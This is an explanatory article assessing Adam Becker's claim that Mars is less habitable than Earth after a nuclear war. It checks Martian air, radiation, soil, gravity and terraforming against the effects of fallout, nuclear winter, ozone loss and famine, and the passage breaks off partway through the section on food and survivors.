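# Adam Becker's claim that Mars is less habitable than Earth after nuclear war

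## What Becker claims and what he is answering

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues that Mars is a worse place for people than Earth would be after any disaster, including nuclear war. He is answering Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, who wants to build a city on Mars so that humanity would survive a catastrophe on Earth. Becker thinks the plan makes no sense, because the survivors on Earth would still be on the better planet.

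Habitability here means how little technology people need to stay alive in a place. People have lived in most parts of Earth with clothing, fire, shelter and whatever food they could find. Nobody has been to Mars yet, and anyone there would need an oxygen supply and either a pressure suit or a sealed room at all times.

Becker claims that Mars is less habitable than Earth would be after a nuclear war. He also claims that Musk's proposed Mars settlement would be useless as a backup for humanity. A person could accept the first claim and still reject the second.

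### Becker and his book

Becker earned his doctorate in computational cosmology at the University of Michigan in 2012, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?*. He told Gil Duran, in the episode *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy* of Duran's podcast, that the work meant writing a fair amount of code to analyze statistically how matter is arranged in space. He then became a journalist, and his first book, *What Is Real?* (2018), was about quantum physics.

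Neither the surface of Mars nor the effects of nuclear weapons was Becker's research field. In StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, he told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that where he lacked expertise, he read books on the subject and interviewed people who had it. He also asked the technology executives for interviews, and almost all refused.

As a child, Becker watched *Star Trek* and assumed the future lay in space. "But then I grew up," he writes in *More Everything Forever*, the book in which he attacks Musk's plan. Basic Books published it in April 2025, but Becker told Justin Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that he handed in the final edits two or three days before the American election of November 2024. The book therefore deals with Musk's plans as they stood then.

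Becker's book devotes one chapter, "Dumpster Fire Space Utopia", to space settlement. Its wider target is what he calls the ideology of technological salvation. tedp, in *Technological Salvation?*, quotes him describing it as "the dream of technology as salvation from all threats". In the Next Big Idea Club's *Um, No, We're Not Colonizing Mars*, Becker defines it more fully as the belief that technology can solve every problem, including fundamentally social or political ones. He sees this belief in Musk's plans for Mars, Jeff Bezos's plans for giant space stations, and Sam Altman's hope that artificial intelligence will take care of global warming.

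Nuclear war is one of Becker's examples of a problem that technology will not solve. In a passage that Hendrix read aloud to him, Becker lists "the lurking potential for nuclear war" with global warming and inequality as social problems requiring social solutions. In another passage, which readers have posted on Goodreads' *More Everything Forever Quotes*, he grants that technology made nuclear war possible but blames geopolitics for the continuing danger, and adds that people could choose to get rid of the weapons. For him, then, a city on Mars is the wrong kind of answer to nuclear war, whether or not it would work.

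### Musk's plan

The backup rationale is the argument that a settlement on Mars would let humanity survive a catastrophe that destroys it on Earth. Becker summarised Musk's version in Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*. Musk wants a million people living on Mars by 2050, in a colony that will survive even if the rockets from Earth stop coming. The colony would have to be self-sufficient, able to replace everything it uses. Its purpose, in the phrase Becker attributes to Musk, is to preserve "the light of consciousness".

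On StarTalk, Becker also mentioned that an asteroid strike, a nuclear war "or something" might stop the rockets. He told the Next Big Idea Club that the timetable is one launch a day for years, and that Musk claims humanity will go extinct if the settlement does not happen soon.

A launch every day from 2025 to 2050 comes to roughly 9,000 launches, so each ship would have to carry about 110 people, even if no flights were set aside for cargo. The largest crew ever launched on one mission was eight, as Becker pointed out to Truthdig, and they went only to Earth orbit, a couple of hours from home. The trip to Mars takes at least six to nine months.

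All of this is Musk's plan as a hostile critic tells it. A separate account, in Undark's *A Skeptical Look at Grand Designs for the Future*, agrees on the main points. The reviewer, Dan Falk, writes that Musk has suggested a million people may live on Mars by 2050, and that part of his motive is to have a "back up" planet in case a catastrophe makes Earth uninhabitable. (SpaceX has since turned to building a city on the Moon first, according to an Ars Technica article of February 2026 that a commenter quotes under the blog post *Mars as a refuge for humanity?* (2024).)

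The triggering event is Earth becoming uninhabitable in Falk's description and the rockets stopping in Becker's. A nuclear war could easily stop the rockets without making Earth uninhabitable, and a settlement meant to survive without rockets would serve a different purpose from one meant to survive after Earth becomes uninhabitable.

### Three versions of the claim

Becker has compared Mars with three different Earths, and the comparisons are not equally bold.

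Becker's most modest comparison is with Earth as it is now, at its harshest. "Mars would make Antarctica look like Tahiti," he writes in the book, a line quoted by both Undark and The Space Review's *More Everything Forever* (2025). His reasons are that Mars has too much radiation, too little gravity and no air, and that its dirt is "made of poison", by which he means perchlorates, toxic chlorine-oxygen salts in the soil. Splice Today's *Facing Space-Based Reality* (2025) quotes the chapter's claim that exposure to Martian air "would boil the saliva off an astronaut's tongue while they ...".

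Becker expanded on the Antarctic comparison for Truthdig. People who spend the winter at the South Pole cannot leave for six months or more, but they can step outside, look at the sky and breathe. Few people want to do it even so, and Becker called it "a walk in the park compared to Mars". The comparison is with Antarctica today, so it bears on the idea of Mars as a backup only if Earth after a disaster would be no worse than that, which needs a separate argument.

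Becker's second comparison is with Earth after a disaster, nearly always the asteroid impact that killed off most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Even after an event like that, he told the Next Big Idea Club, "Earth would still be more habitable than Mars". He said much the same to Truthdig. In February 2026 he told Rei Takver, in *Tech Billionaires' AI Space Empire Fantasies* on the climate news site DeSmog, that it would "still be nicer to be on Earth" after such an impact. His evidence is that mammals survived the impact, whereas no mammal could live unprotected on Mars for more than a few minutes.

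The boldest version of Becker's claim covers every possible disaster. Becker told Duran that Musk wants a self-sufficient Mars in case of some disaster on Earth, but that "there's no disaster that could befall Earth" and leave Mars as the better choice. The book seems to make a similar argument. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *More Everything Forever*, Becker argues that the cold, low gravity and lack of oxygen and water on Mars mean that fixing Earth will always be the better option. This is a slightly different claim, because it compares repairing Earth with settling Mars, while the remark to Duran compares the planets themselves.

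The difference between the second and third versions matters because fossils can show that mammals survived one asteroid, but not that people would survive whatever comes next. A single disaster bad enough to leave Earth worse than Mars would refute the general claim but not the claim about the asteroid.

Becker claims that no disaster could make Mars a better option than Earth, and he names nuclear war as one of the events that Musk's settlement would have to outlive. The comparison between Mars and Earth after a nuclear war is best read as an inference from that general claim, and he does not support it with a separate study of fallout or the climate after a war. The passages on nuclear war that Hendrix and Goodreads readers picked out of the book are about politics and do not mention Mars.

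Becker told Truthdig that people might never live on Mars, though he does not say they never will. He said that settlement is not inevitable and that the technology is nowhere near ready now or in the foreseeable future. The Space Review quotes his book as saying that a large city on Mars "probably isn't possible in the first place", but he does not qualify his remark about disasters with "probably".

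Becker also objects on moral grounds, and told Takver that even the idea of a backup for humanity is "inherently problematic". Undark quotes a passage from the book in which the astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz, whom Becker interviewed, explains that talk of backing up humanity lets people avoid responsibility because it looks like a "Get Out of Jail Free card". This objection is separate from the habitability argument because it would apply even if Mars were pleasant.

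### Who said it earlier

The comparison with nuclear war is older than Becker's book. Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, made it in *A City on Mars* (2023), their book about the practical and legal problems of living in space. They write that an Earth with climate change, nuclear war and even "zombies and werewolves" would still be "a way better place than Mars". Their reason is very close to the definition of habitability above. "Staying alive on Earth requires fire and a pointy stick," they write, while staying alive in space takes equipment that people can barely manufacture on Earth.

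Weinersmith and Weinersmith share Becker's view of the planets, and state it in nearly the same words, but their conclusion is milder. They object to the hurry and reject Mars as protection against any near-term catastrophe, because no settlement founded soon could survive the loss of Earth. But they think a multiplanetary humanity could plausibly be harder to wipe out over the very long term, and that there is "a decent case" for a reserve of people living elsewhere.

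Barack Obama made the comparison a few months later, on 13 March 2024, at a renewable energy conference in Paris. *Protect Earth instead of colonising Mars, Obama says* (2024), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, quotes him as saying, "Even after a nuclear war, Earth would be more liveable than Mars." He was talking about Silicon Valley "tycoons" who build spaceships, and he argued that Earth would still have oxygen even if nobody did anything about climate change. He wanted the money spent on looking after this planet and thought space travel should be for knowledge and discovery.

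### The argument in steps

Becker never sets out the whole argument in order, so the steps below are put together from the book and the interviews. Steps 1 to 4 compare the planets, and steps 5 to 7 deal with the idea of Mars as a backup. Step 6 is about the size of the economy a settlement would need, which doesn't depend on the state of Earth after a war. Becker told Duran that it would take at least half a billion to a billion people, because "you can't just be a hunter-gatherer on Mars". Weinersmith and Weinersmith say only that economic independence may require millions.

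1. The air on Mars would kill an unprotected person within minutes, and people with air to breathe would still face radiation, low gravity and toxic soil.
2. Everyone on Mars would therefore depend on advanced technology for as long as they lived there.
3. After any disaster, Earth would still have breathable air and other conditions that let mammals live without machines, so people on Earth would need less technology than people on Mars.
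4. Nuclear war is one such disaster. Earth after a nuclear war would therefore be more habitable than Mars.
5. Since Earth would remain the better place to live, no disaster could give people a good reason to prefer Mars.
6. A settlement on Mars could outlive the loss of supplies from Earth only if it were self-sufficient, which would take an industrial economy of at least half a billion people. Musk plans for one million.
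7. Mars would offer neither a better home than the damaged Earth nor one that could keep going without it, so the backup fails.

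## What Mars would do to a person

The first two steps of Becker's argument concern only Mars, and spacecraft have measured most of the conditions he lists. The thin air would kill a person fastest, followed by the cold. Radiation and toxic soil would normally take years to kill. Nobody knows what low gravity would do to the body over a lifetime.

### Air

The air pressure in Gale Crater, which NASA's Curiosity rover has been exploring since 2012, averages about 8 millibars, and the air is 95% carbon dioxide, according to Guo, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Influence of Mars Topography on Radiation Dose*. Because the crater floor is unusually low, the pressure there is higher than the average for the whole planet, which is about 6 millibars. Sea-level pressure on Earth is about 1,013 millibars.

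Water's boiling point falls with pressure. It is 37°C, or body temperature, at 63 millibars and about 4°C at 8 millibars. Saliva, tears and the moisture lining the lungs are exposed to the surrounding air, so they would boil on Mars. They would not scald, because they would be no hotter than the body and would cool as they evaporated. Blood vessels would keep the blood under enough pressure to stop it boiling straight away, but water vapor would form in the soft tissues and make them swell.

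Becker's line about saliva boiling off an astronaut's tongue is therefore correct, and at least one person has felt it happen. In 1966 Jim LeBlanc, a NASA technician, was testing a spacesuit in a vacuum chamber when a hose came loose and the suit lost pressure. He passed out after about 14 seconds, and the last thing he remembered was the saliva on his tongue starting to bubble. His colleagues let air back into the chamber and he recovered.

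Lack of oxygen would kill an unprotected person on Mars. They would be unconscious in about 15 seconds and dead within a few minutes, as Becker says. His phrase "no air" is imprecise because Mars has an atmosphere, but people cannot breathe it.

A person on Mars would need a pressure suit or a sealed room, with a supply of oxygen. Becker accepted on StarTalk that people could make oxygen there, but said it wasn't easy. NASA's MOXIE, an instrument on the Perseverance rover, extracted up to 12 grams an hour from the Martian air between 2021 and 2023. A person needs roughly 840 grams a day, about three times what MOXIE could have made at its peak rate. Scott Solomon, a biologist at Rice University, said in Illinois Public Media's *Do humans have a future on Mars?* that settlers could also melt ice for drinking water or split it into hydrogen and oxygen.

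### Cold

The average temperature on Mars is around −60°C. In Gale Crater, near the equator, summer afternoons can approach the freezing point of water, but nights fall to about −80°C. The poles reach about −125°C in winter.

An average day on Mars is about as cold as a winter day at the South Pole, where midwinter temperatures average about −60°C. Other parts of the Antarctic interior get colder, and Vostok, a Russian station on the high ice sheet, recorded −89.2°C in July 1983. The Martian cold may be easier to dress for, because the thin air carries heat away slowly and the wind has little force. Insulation and a reliable heater would protect people from it, though a settlement that lost power at night could freeze within hours.

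Becker's remark that Mars would make Antarctica look like Tahiti is a poor guide to the temperature but a fair one to everything else. The air at the South Pole is at about two-thirds of sea-level pressure, but people can breathe it. If a generator fails, someone can put on a parka and go out to fix it. A cracked window in Antarctica lets in a draft, but on Mars it could kill everyone in the room. Antarctica also has full Earth gravity, enough atmosphere to stop most cosmic rays, snow that melts into drinkable water, and flights in summer.

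### Radiation

Radiation reaches Mars constantly in the form of cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles mostly from outside the solar system. Solar storms add bursts of particles that last for hours or days. Earth's magnetic field and thick atmosphere block most of this radiation, but Mars has no global magnetic field, and its air pressure is less than 1% of Earth's.

Curiosity carries a detector that measured radiation on the way to Mars and has measured it on the surface ever since. Science in the Classroom's *Curiosity tells all about Mars' radiation environment* reprints the first paper on the surface readings, which Donald Hassler and colleagues published in 2014. Over the first 300 Martian days, cosmic rays delivered an average of 0.21 milligrays a day. Milligrays measure the energy the body absorbs, but some particles do more damage than others for the same energy, so the researchers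 multiplied this figure by a quality factor of 3.05. This gave a dose, weighted for harm, of 0.64 millisieverts (mSv) a day. The same calculation for the journey inside the spacecraft gives 0.48 milligrays × 3.82, or about 1.8 mSv a day.

Later readings are similar, but they vary with the Sun's 11-year cycle because an active Sun's magnetic field deflects more cosmic rays. Hassler, in *Preparing for Human Exploration*, gives average surface doses of 0.74 mSv a day when the Sun is quiet and 0.44 when it is active. He puts the dose in transit at 1.6 mSv a day, slightly lower than the earlier figure.

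Computer models broadly match the detector's readings. Ralha, Teles and colleagues (2024), in *Effective dose equivalent estimation for humans on Mars*, compared four earlier models with readings from the winter of 2015–16. The models gave between 0.47 and 0.69 mSv a day, and the detector measured 0.61. Their own model first gave 0.90, but they traced the excess to how the software handled protons, and a different method lowered the estimate to 0.71.

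For comparison, the average natural background on Earth is about 2.4 mSv a year, according to *Radiation on Earth or in Space*.

| Place | Dose per day (mSv) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a spacecraft on the way to Mars | 1.6 to 1.8 | Hassler; Science in the Classroom |
| Surface of Mars, quiet Sun | 0.74 | Hassler |
| Surface of Mars, active Sun | 0.44 | Hassler |
| International Space Station | 0.4 to 1.0 | Hassler |
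| Earth, natural background | 0.007 | *Radiation on Earth or in Space* |

Becker told StarTalk that people on the surface of Mars get "pretty much the same radiation dose" as they would in space. Surface readings are about a quarter to a half of those taken in transit, so his claim is wrong by a factor of two or more. Mars blocks radiation from the half of the sky below the horizon, and its atmosphere, though thin, shields better than the spacecraft's walls did. Solomon made much the same mistake when he said that people on Mars would get almost full-strength radiation from space.

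The daily radiation dose on the Martian surface is close to the dose on the International Space Station, where astronauts have lived for up to a year at a time. Becker contrasted the two because Earth's magnetic field protects the station. It does, but the ground and atmosphere on Mars also block some radiation. Both doses are around a hundred times the background level on Earth.

Becker also said that Mark Watney, the astronaut stranded on Mars in the film *The Martian*, would in reality come home and be "dead of cancer in a couple of years". This can be checked against the readings. In Andy Weir's novel, on which the film is based, Watney spends about 124 days travelling to Mars, 549 Martian days (564 Earth days) on the surface and about 211 days coming back.

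- In transit: 335 days × 1.84 mSv = 616 mSv
- On the surface: 564 days × 0.64 mSv = 361 mSv
- Total: 977 mSv, or about 1 sievert

Watney's total radiation dose depends on when in the solar cycle he goes. *Radiation environment in exploration-class space missions and plants' responses* estimates the daily doses for both ends of the cycle, and by its figures he would receive about 0.9 sieverts under an active Sun and 1.3 under a quiet one. More than half of that would come from the journeys. This fits the finding of Zeitlin, Hassler and colleagues (2013), in *Measurements of Energetic Particle Radiation in Transit to Mars*, that the shortest round trip with current propulsion would expose a traveller to 0.66 sieverts, not counting any time on Mars.

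A dose of 1 sievert is associated with an increase of five percentage points in the risk of fatal cancer, according to SwRI (2013), the institute that led the detector work. About one American in five dies of cancer, so Watney's lifetime risk would rise from roughly 20% to 25%. If the radiation did kill him, it would probably be decades later. Even leukemia, which radiation causes fastest, usually takes more than two years to appear. Watney would have reached or passed the career limits that space agencies set for astronauts, which Hassler lists as about 0.6 to 1 sievert, but he would most likely not die of cancer.

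The five percent figure is uncertain because, as Hassler notes, it rests mainly on studies of Japanese atomic bomb survivors, who received their dose in an instant and mostly as gamma rays. Astronauts would absorb a mixture of protons, neutrons and heavy ions over years. Radiation also damages the heart and the nervous system, which the cancer figure leaves out. The harm could well be greater than five percent suggests, but nothing in these measurements supports the idea that the radiation would kill someone within two years.

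A large solar storm could do damage much faster. By one estimate, the storm of August 1972 would have given an astronaut in a spacesuit in open space about 1.4 grays to the bone marrow, enough to cause radiation sickness. The Martian atmosphere stops the weaker particles, so the dose on the ground would have been lower. Curiosity has recorded more than a dozen storms, and *Lessons Learned from a Solar Cycle of Space Radiation Measurements* (Hassler, Wimmer-Schweingruber and colleagues, 2025) lists the one in May 2024 as the largest. It would have given someone standing beside the rover a non-deadly dose of 8.1 milligrays, according to JPL's *NASA Watches Mars Light Up During Epic Solar Storm* (2024). Cosmic rays, at their ordinary rate of 0.21 milligrays a day, would take more than five weeks to deliver as much.

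Settlers would be worse off than Watney because they would not go home. Someone living in the open at 0.64 mSv a day would collect 1 sievert in a little over four years and about 7 sieverts in thirty. The radiation from cosmic rays would not die away over time as it does with fallout on Earth.

The practical way to limit radiation exposure is to live underground. According to Science in the Classroom, shielding made of Martian soil keeps improving up to a thickness of about 3 meters, beyond which the ground's natural radioactivity matters more than cosmic rays. Cliffs offer limited protection. Guo and colleagues found that the terrain around Curiosity cut the dose by 19% at most, and at one stop, where rock hid about 19% of the sky, the dose fell by only 5%. Cosmic rays that hit rock knock out new particles, some of which fly back up. In *From the top of Martian Olympus to deep craters and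 beneath*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that neutrons produced this way remain a serious concern below the surface, so a thin layer of soil is not enough.

Becker is therefore right that radiation is a serious problem for a settlement, but he exaggerates it in both of his statements on StarTalk. Settlers could solve most of the problem by digging shelters, but they would have to spend most of their lives indoors.

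### Soil

In 2008, NASA's Phoenix lander mixed soil from the northern plains of Mars with water in an onboard laboratory. Michael Hecht and colleagues reported in 2009 that the soil was about half a percent perchlorate by weight. Perchlorates interfere with the thyroid gland's uptake of iodine, which the gland needs to make hormones. The risk is greatest for fetuses and young children, whose brains need those hormones to develop.

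The US Environmental Protection Agency's safe dose of perchlorate is 0.7 micrograms a day per kilogram of body weight, or about 50 micrograms for a 70-kilogram adult. At half a percent perchlorate, 10 milligrams of Martian soil would contain that much, and someone living in a dusty habitat could easily swallow it. But the limit includes a tenfold safety margin, and doctors once treated overactive thyroids with hundreds of milligrams of perchlorate a day. Becker's "made of poison" is a fair warning against eating the soil or breathing its dust for years, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that touching the soil would kill them.

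Martian dust has other hazards too, which Justin Wang and colleagues reviewed in the journal *GeoHealth* in 2025. The grains average about 3 micrometers across, small enough to get deep into the lungs, and they contain silica and toxic metals as well as perchlorates. The researchers recommend keeping dust out of the habitat with filters and self-cleaning suits, and suggest iodine supplements to protect the thyroid.

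Becker told StarTalk that settlers would have to bring all their food because they couldn't grow it on Mars, and that Watney's potatoes in *The Martian* would have been poisonous. The potatoes probably would have been, since Watney planted them in untreated soil, which contains toxic salts called perchlorates. But the claim that settlers couldn't grow food goes too far. Perchlorates dissolve easily, and Illinois Public Media reports Solomon's view that settlers could probably rinse them out, though it would take a lot of water. Settlers could also grow crops in water instead of soil.

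Some bacteria break perchlorate down into chloride and oxygen, so the poison could be a modest source of oxygen. A metric ton of soil with half a percent perchlorate contains 5 kilograms of it. About 3.2 kilograms of that is oxygen, which would last one person less than four days.

### Gravity

Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's. Most of what doctors know about low gravity comes from astronauts in orbit, who are effectively weightless. The muscles that hold their bodies upright weaken. Their bones, which respond to the pull of the muscles, lose calcium and phosphorus. Astronauts can lose more than 1% of the bone density in their hips each month. About two hours of exercise a day slows the loss but doesn't fully prevent it.

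Nobody has lived in Martian gravity. The only people who have spent more than moments in partial gravity are the 12 astronauts who walked on the Moon, and none of them stayed longer than about three days. Solomon described one of them, James Irwin of Apollo 15, who developed an irregular heartbeat during his mission and had a heart attack two years later. It's impossible to tell whether lunar gravity contributed. Irwin was also exhausted and had lost about 5% of his body weight, and astronauts as a group do not have more heart trouble than other people.

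Animal experiments are slightly more informative. Takuto Hayashi and colleagues reported in 2023 on mice that lived for several weeks in a space station centrifuge that imitated the Moon's gravity, which is one-sixth of Earth's. Their leg muscles did not waste away as those of weightless mice did, but the muscle fibers still changed type. Mars has more than twice the Moon's gravity, so this is mildly good news for settlers' muscles, though it doesn't show what would happen to people over decades.

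Much less is known about reproduction. NASA flew pregnant rats on the space shuttle in the 1990s, and they gave birth after landing. In work published in 2023, Teruhiko Wakayama and colleagues thawed mouse embryos on the space station and found that they could develop normally for four days. Neither experiment covered a whole pregnancy or used Martian gravity. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* calls it an "untested assumption" that people can reproduce and thrive on another planet.

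Becker told Duran that nobody knows whether a woman could carry a pregnancy to term on Mars, or how babies and children would grow there. One solution might be for pregnant women to live for nine months in a centrifuge that gave them Earth gravity. Becker said it would have to be very big to avoid vertigo, and a rough calculation supports this. A centrifuge turning four times a minute would need a radius of about 50 meters, and one turning twice a minute, which most people would find more comfortable, would need about 200 meters. He added that the children might then need the centrifuge until they were grown.

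Becker also says flatly that the gravity on Mars is "too low", which goes further than the evidence. Martian gravity may or may not be enough for a healthy pregnancy or childhood. A settlement that relies on births to maintain its population would need to find out, which would mean raising several generations of animals in Martian gravity before any human child.

### Terraforming

Terraforming means altering a planet to make it more like Earth. If it worked, settlers might one day do without some of the technology they would need on Mars. Musk has suggested exploding nuclear weapons over the polar ice caps to release their carbon dioxide, which would thicken the air and trap heat. Becker told Duran that the caps don't contain enough material to create a livable atmosphere.

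He is right about that. In 2018, Bruce Jakosky and Christopher Edwards used two decades of spacecraft data to add up the known carbon dioxide on Mars. Warming the planet enough for liquid water would take enough carbon dioxide to raise its air pressure to roughly that of Earth. Vaporizing the polar caps would only about double the present pressure, to about 12 millibars, or 1.2% of Earth's, and saliva would still boil. More carbon dioxide is stuck to grains of soil or locked in minerals, but releasing it would mean heating or mining vast areas, and the accessible amount would still be far too small. Jakosky and Edwards concluded that terraforming Mars is not possible with present technology.

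Researchers have more recently proposed ways to warm Mars without a thick atmosphere. Samaneh Ansari, Edwin Kite and colleagues suggested in 2024 that settlers could make tiny rods, about 9 micrometers long, from iron or aluminum in Martian rock and release them into the air. The rods would let sunlight through but block heat from escaping. Gram for gram, they would warm the planet more than 5,000 times as effectively as the best greenhouse gases. In the team's climate models, releasing 30 liters of rods a second for years raised the temperature by 30°C or more, enough to start melting ice.

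Warming Mars would help with the cold, and perhaps with water and crops. It would do almost nothing about the pressure, radiation or gravity, and it would add no oxygen. Erika DeBenedictis and colleagues, who argued in 2025 for more terraforming research, envision warming the planet first and then introducing hardy microbes that photosynthesize. Breathable air is a much more distant goal, so a settlement founded this century would have to make its own.

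## Earth after a nuclear war, compared with Mars

Becker's third step is that Earth would still have breathable air after any disaster. The largest nuclear war that climate scientists have recently modeled in detail would put 150 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere. Producing that much soot would mean burning about 7.5 billion tons of wood, plastic and other fuel, which would use roughly 10 billion tons of oxygen. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tons of oxygen, so it would lose around a thousandth of one percent. Even if every plant on Earth then died and rotted, that would use up only about 0.1% of the oxygen.

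Survivors could breathe, but they would face fallout, cold, hunger and strong ultraviolet light. According to rough figures in CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), the announcement of a Stanford talk by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many people as the explosions.

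### Blast and fallout

The 150-million-ton scenario involves 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons, each about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. If each one burned 90 square kilometers, the fires would cover an area slightly smaller than California, or about 0.3% of Earth's land, and most of the planet's surface would be physically untouched. The burned areas would include many of the world's largest cities, and by one estimate 360 million people would die immediately.

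Fallout would spread further. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil and rubble and coats them with radioactive material. The heavier particles fall within a day, mostly downwind. An explosion high above a city starts more fires but drops much less fallout nearby.

Radiation is where Earth can lose to Mars. The dose rate from fallout falls roughly as time in hours to the power of −1.2, so it drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time. Take a place that receives 1 sievert (Sv) an hour one hour after the explosion:

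- After 7 hours: about 0.1 Sv an hour
- After 2 days: about 0.01 Sv an hour
- After a week: about 0.002 Sv an hour
- Total from the first hour to the end of the week: 5 × (1 − 168^−0.2) = 3.2 Sv

Someone who stayed outdoors all week would receive 3.2 Sv, which can be fatal. A person on the surface of Mars would receive about 0.65 mSv a day and take more than 13 years to accumulate the same dose, which is too slow to cause radiation sickness.

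The fallout would weaken to the Martian rate after about nine months. In a place that started at 10 Sv an hour, the formula gives about five years, which is an upper bound because real fallout decays faster than the formula predicts after about six months. Until the fallout weakens to the Martian rate, an unsheltered person would get less radiation on Mars.

Shelter during the first two days can prevent most of the dose, because about 2.7 of the 3.2 Sv arrive then. A person who spent those two days in a basement that cut the dose tenfold, and the rest of the week outdoors, would receive about 0.8 Sv. Nine centimeters of packed earth stops about half the gamma rays from fallout, so 90 centimeters cuts them about a thousandfold. Cosmic rays are much more energetic, and settlers on Mars would want up to 3 meters of soil overhead for as long as they lived there.

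People on Earth could also move away from the fallout or scrape it off the ground. The formula covers only radiation from outside the body, but cesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, could contaminate food from the worst areas for decades.

### Soot and cold

Nuclear winter is the cooling and darkening that would follow if burning cities sent soot into the upper atmosphere. Rain and snow wash soot out of the air below about 12 kilometers within days or weeks, but soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. Sunlight heats the black particles, which warm the air around them and rise further.

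Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, simulated the effects of 150 million tons of soot, rounding down an earlier estimate of 180 million tons to allow for rain. In the simulation, they spread the soot evenly over the United States and Russia during one week in May, at an altitude of roughly 9 to 13 kilometers. They treated it as pure black carbon, without the other compounds found in real smoke. They called the war "a near worst case scenario".

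In the simulation, the sunlight reaching the ground fell to 30–40% of normal for the first six months. It stayed below 40% for three years and took about ten to recover. A year after the war, the average global temperature was 9.5°C lower. Summers in the middle of North America and Eurasia were at least 20°C colder than usual, and in Iowa the nightly minimum rose above freezing only once in two years. Global rain and snowfall dropped by up to 58%, and the Asian summer monsoon failed for at least seven years.

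In 2007, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and colleagues simulated the same amount of soot with an older NASA model. They found similar cooling, although the soot lasted longer in their simulation. The agreement suggests that the soot would reliably cause this cooling. It doesn't show that a war would produce that much soot or lift it that high, because both simulations started with the soot already at that height.

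### The dispute over soot

In a 2018 study, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated both the fires and the climate effects of a war in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. Earlier researchers had assumed that such a war would put 5 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere. Starting from that assumption, Reisner's team found similar cooling. But the fires they simulated produced 3.7 million tons of soot, nearly all of which stayed below 12 kilometers, and none of their simulations led to a nuclear winter.

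Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had modeled a suburb of Atlanta, with much less to burn than a dense city, and had stopped the fire simulation too early. Reisner's team ran further simulations and stood by its result. In 2022, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps identified another reason the results might differ. Water vapor condenses in a rising plume and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher. In their simulations, firestorm smoke reached the stratosphere only with this extra heat.

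Evidence from real fires gives each side some support. Smoke from a 2017 forest fire in British Columbia rose from about 12 kilometers to above 20 within weeks, according to Coupe and colleagues, so soot does lift itself once it is high enough. On the other hand, Andreev (2026), in *Опасения подтверждаются* ("Fears Are Confirmed"), recalls that Carl Sagan predicted climate effects in Asia when Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991. The smoke stayed below about 6 kilometers and the effects were regional. But smoke from scattered oil wells may rise less than smoke from a burning city.

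The same article describes how researchers tried to get better evidence from Hiroshima. They used a note in the *Enola Gay*'s flight log, timed 97 minutes after the explosion, to calculate how high the smoke rose. Even a reliable height would leave much uncertain, because Hiroshima in 1945 was built mostly of wood.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review by a National Academies committee, requested by the US Congress. The committee did no modeling of its own and did not estimate the cooling from any particular war. It found that the fires and their emissions are among the least certain steps in calculating a war's environmental effects, and that historical urban fires may be a poor guide to modern ones. It also thought a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the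 number assumed in the scenario that produces 150 million tons of soot.

Becker's comparison does not depend on whether Reisner or Coupe is right. If Reisner is right, Earth after the war would be warmer, brighter and easier to farm than Coupe's simulation suggests. The rest of the comparison therefore uses the 150-million-ton case, which is the hardest test for Becker's claim.

### Ozone

Hot soot in the stratosphere would also destroy ozone, which blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In a 2021 simulation by Bardeen and colleagues, a war that produced 150 million tons of soot destroyed up to 75% of the world's ozone. The smoke shaded the ground at first, but as it cleared, the UV index in the tropics rose above 35 for about four years. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme.

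A small nuclear war might do disproportionate damage to the ozone layer. Bardeen's team found a 25% loss of ozone after a simulated war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 million tons of soot. In 2025, Simchan Yook and colleagues included chlorine and bromine from burning cities and found a loss of about 40%. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports newer simulations by Zhihong Zhuo's team, in which a war between the two countries harmed the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

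Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, estimated how nuclear war would change the number of deaths from skin cancer. The smaller war led to up to 75,000 extra deaths over a century. The larger war led to about 17,000 fewer deaths than normal, because the years of smoke outweighed the strong sunlight that followed. They assumed that people would spend as much time outdoors as before and take no extra precautions.

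On Earth after a nuclear war, hats, clothing and shade would protect people from most of the ultraviolet, but their crops would still be exposed. Mars has almost no ozone, and its surface receives short-wavelength ultraviolet that Earth's atmosphere blocks almost completely. This would make little difference to settlers, who would need a suit whenever they went outside.

### Food and survivors

Hunger would kill far more people than ultraviolet light. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues used the simulated climates in models of crops and fisheries. After the largest simulated war, calories from the main crops fell by about 90% within three or four years. Fish catches fell less because the ocean cooled less than the land, but fish provide only a small share of the world's calories.

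Xia's team estimated that more than 5 billion people would be without food by the end of the second year. They used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so roughly a billion people would be left after also subtracting the immediate deaths. They assumed that international trade would stop and that each country would turn half its livestock grain into human food. They did not account for farmers switching to hardier crops or building greenhouses, which makes the estimate too high. They also left out fuel and fertilizer shortages and ultraviolet damage to plants, which makes it too low.

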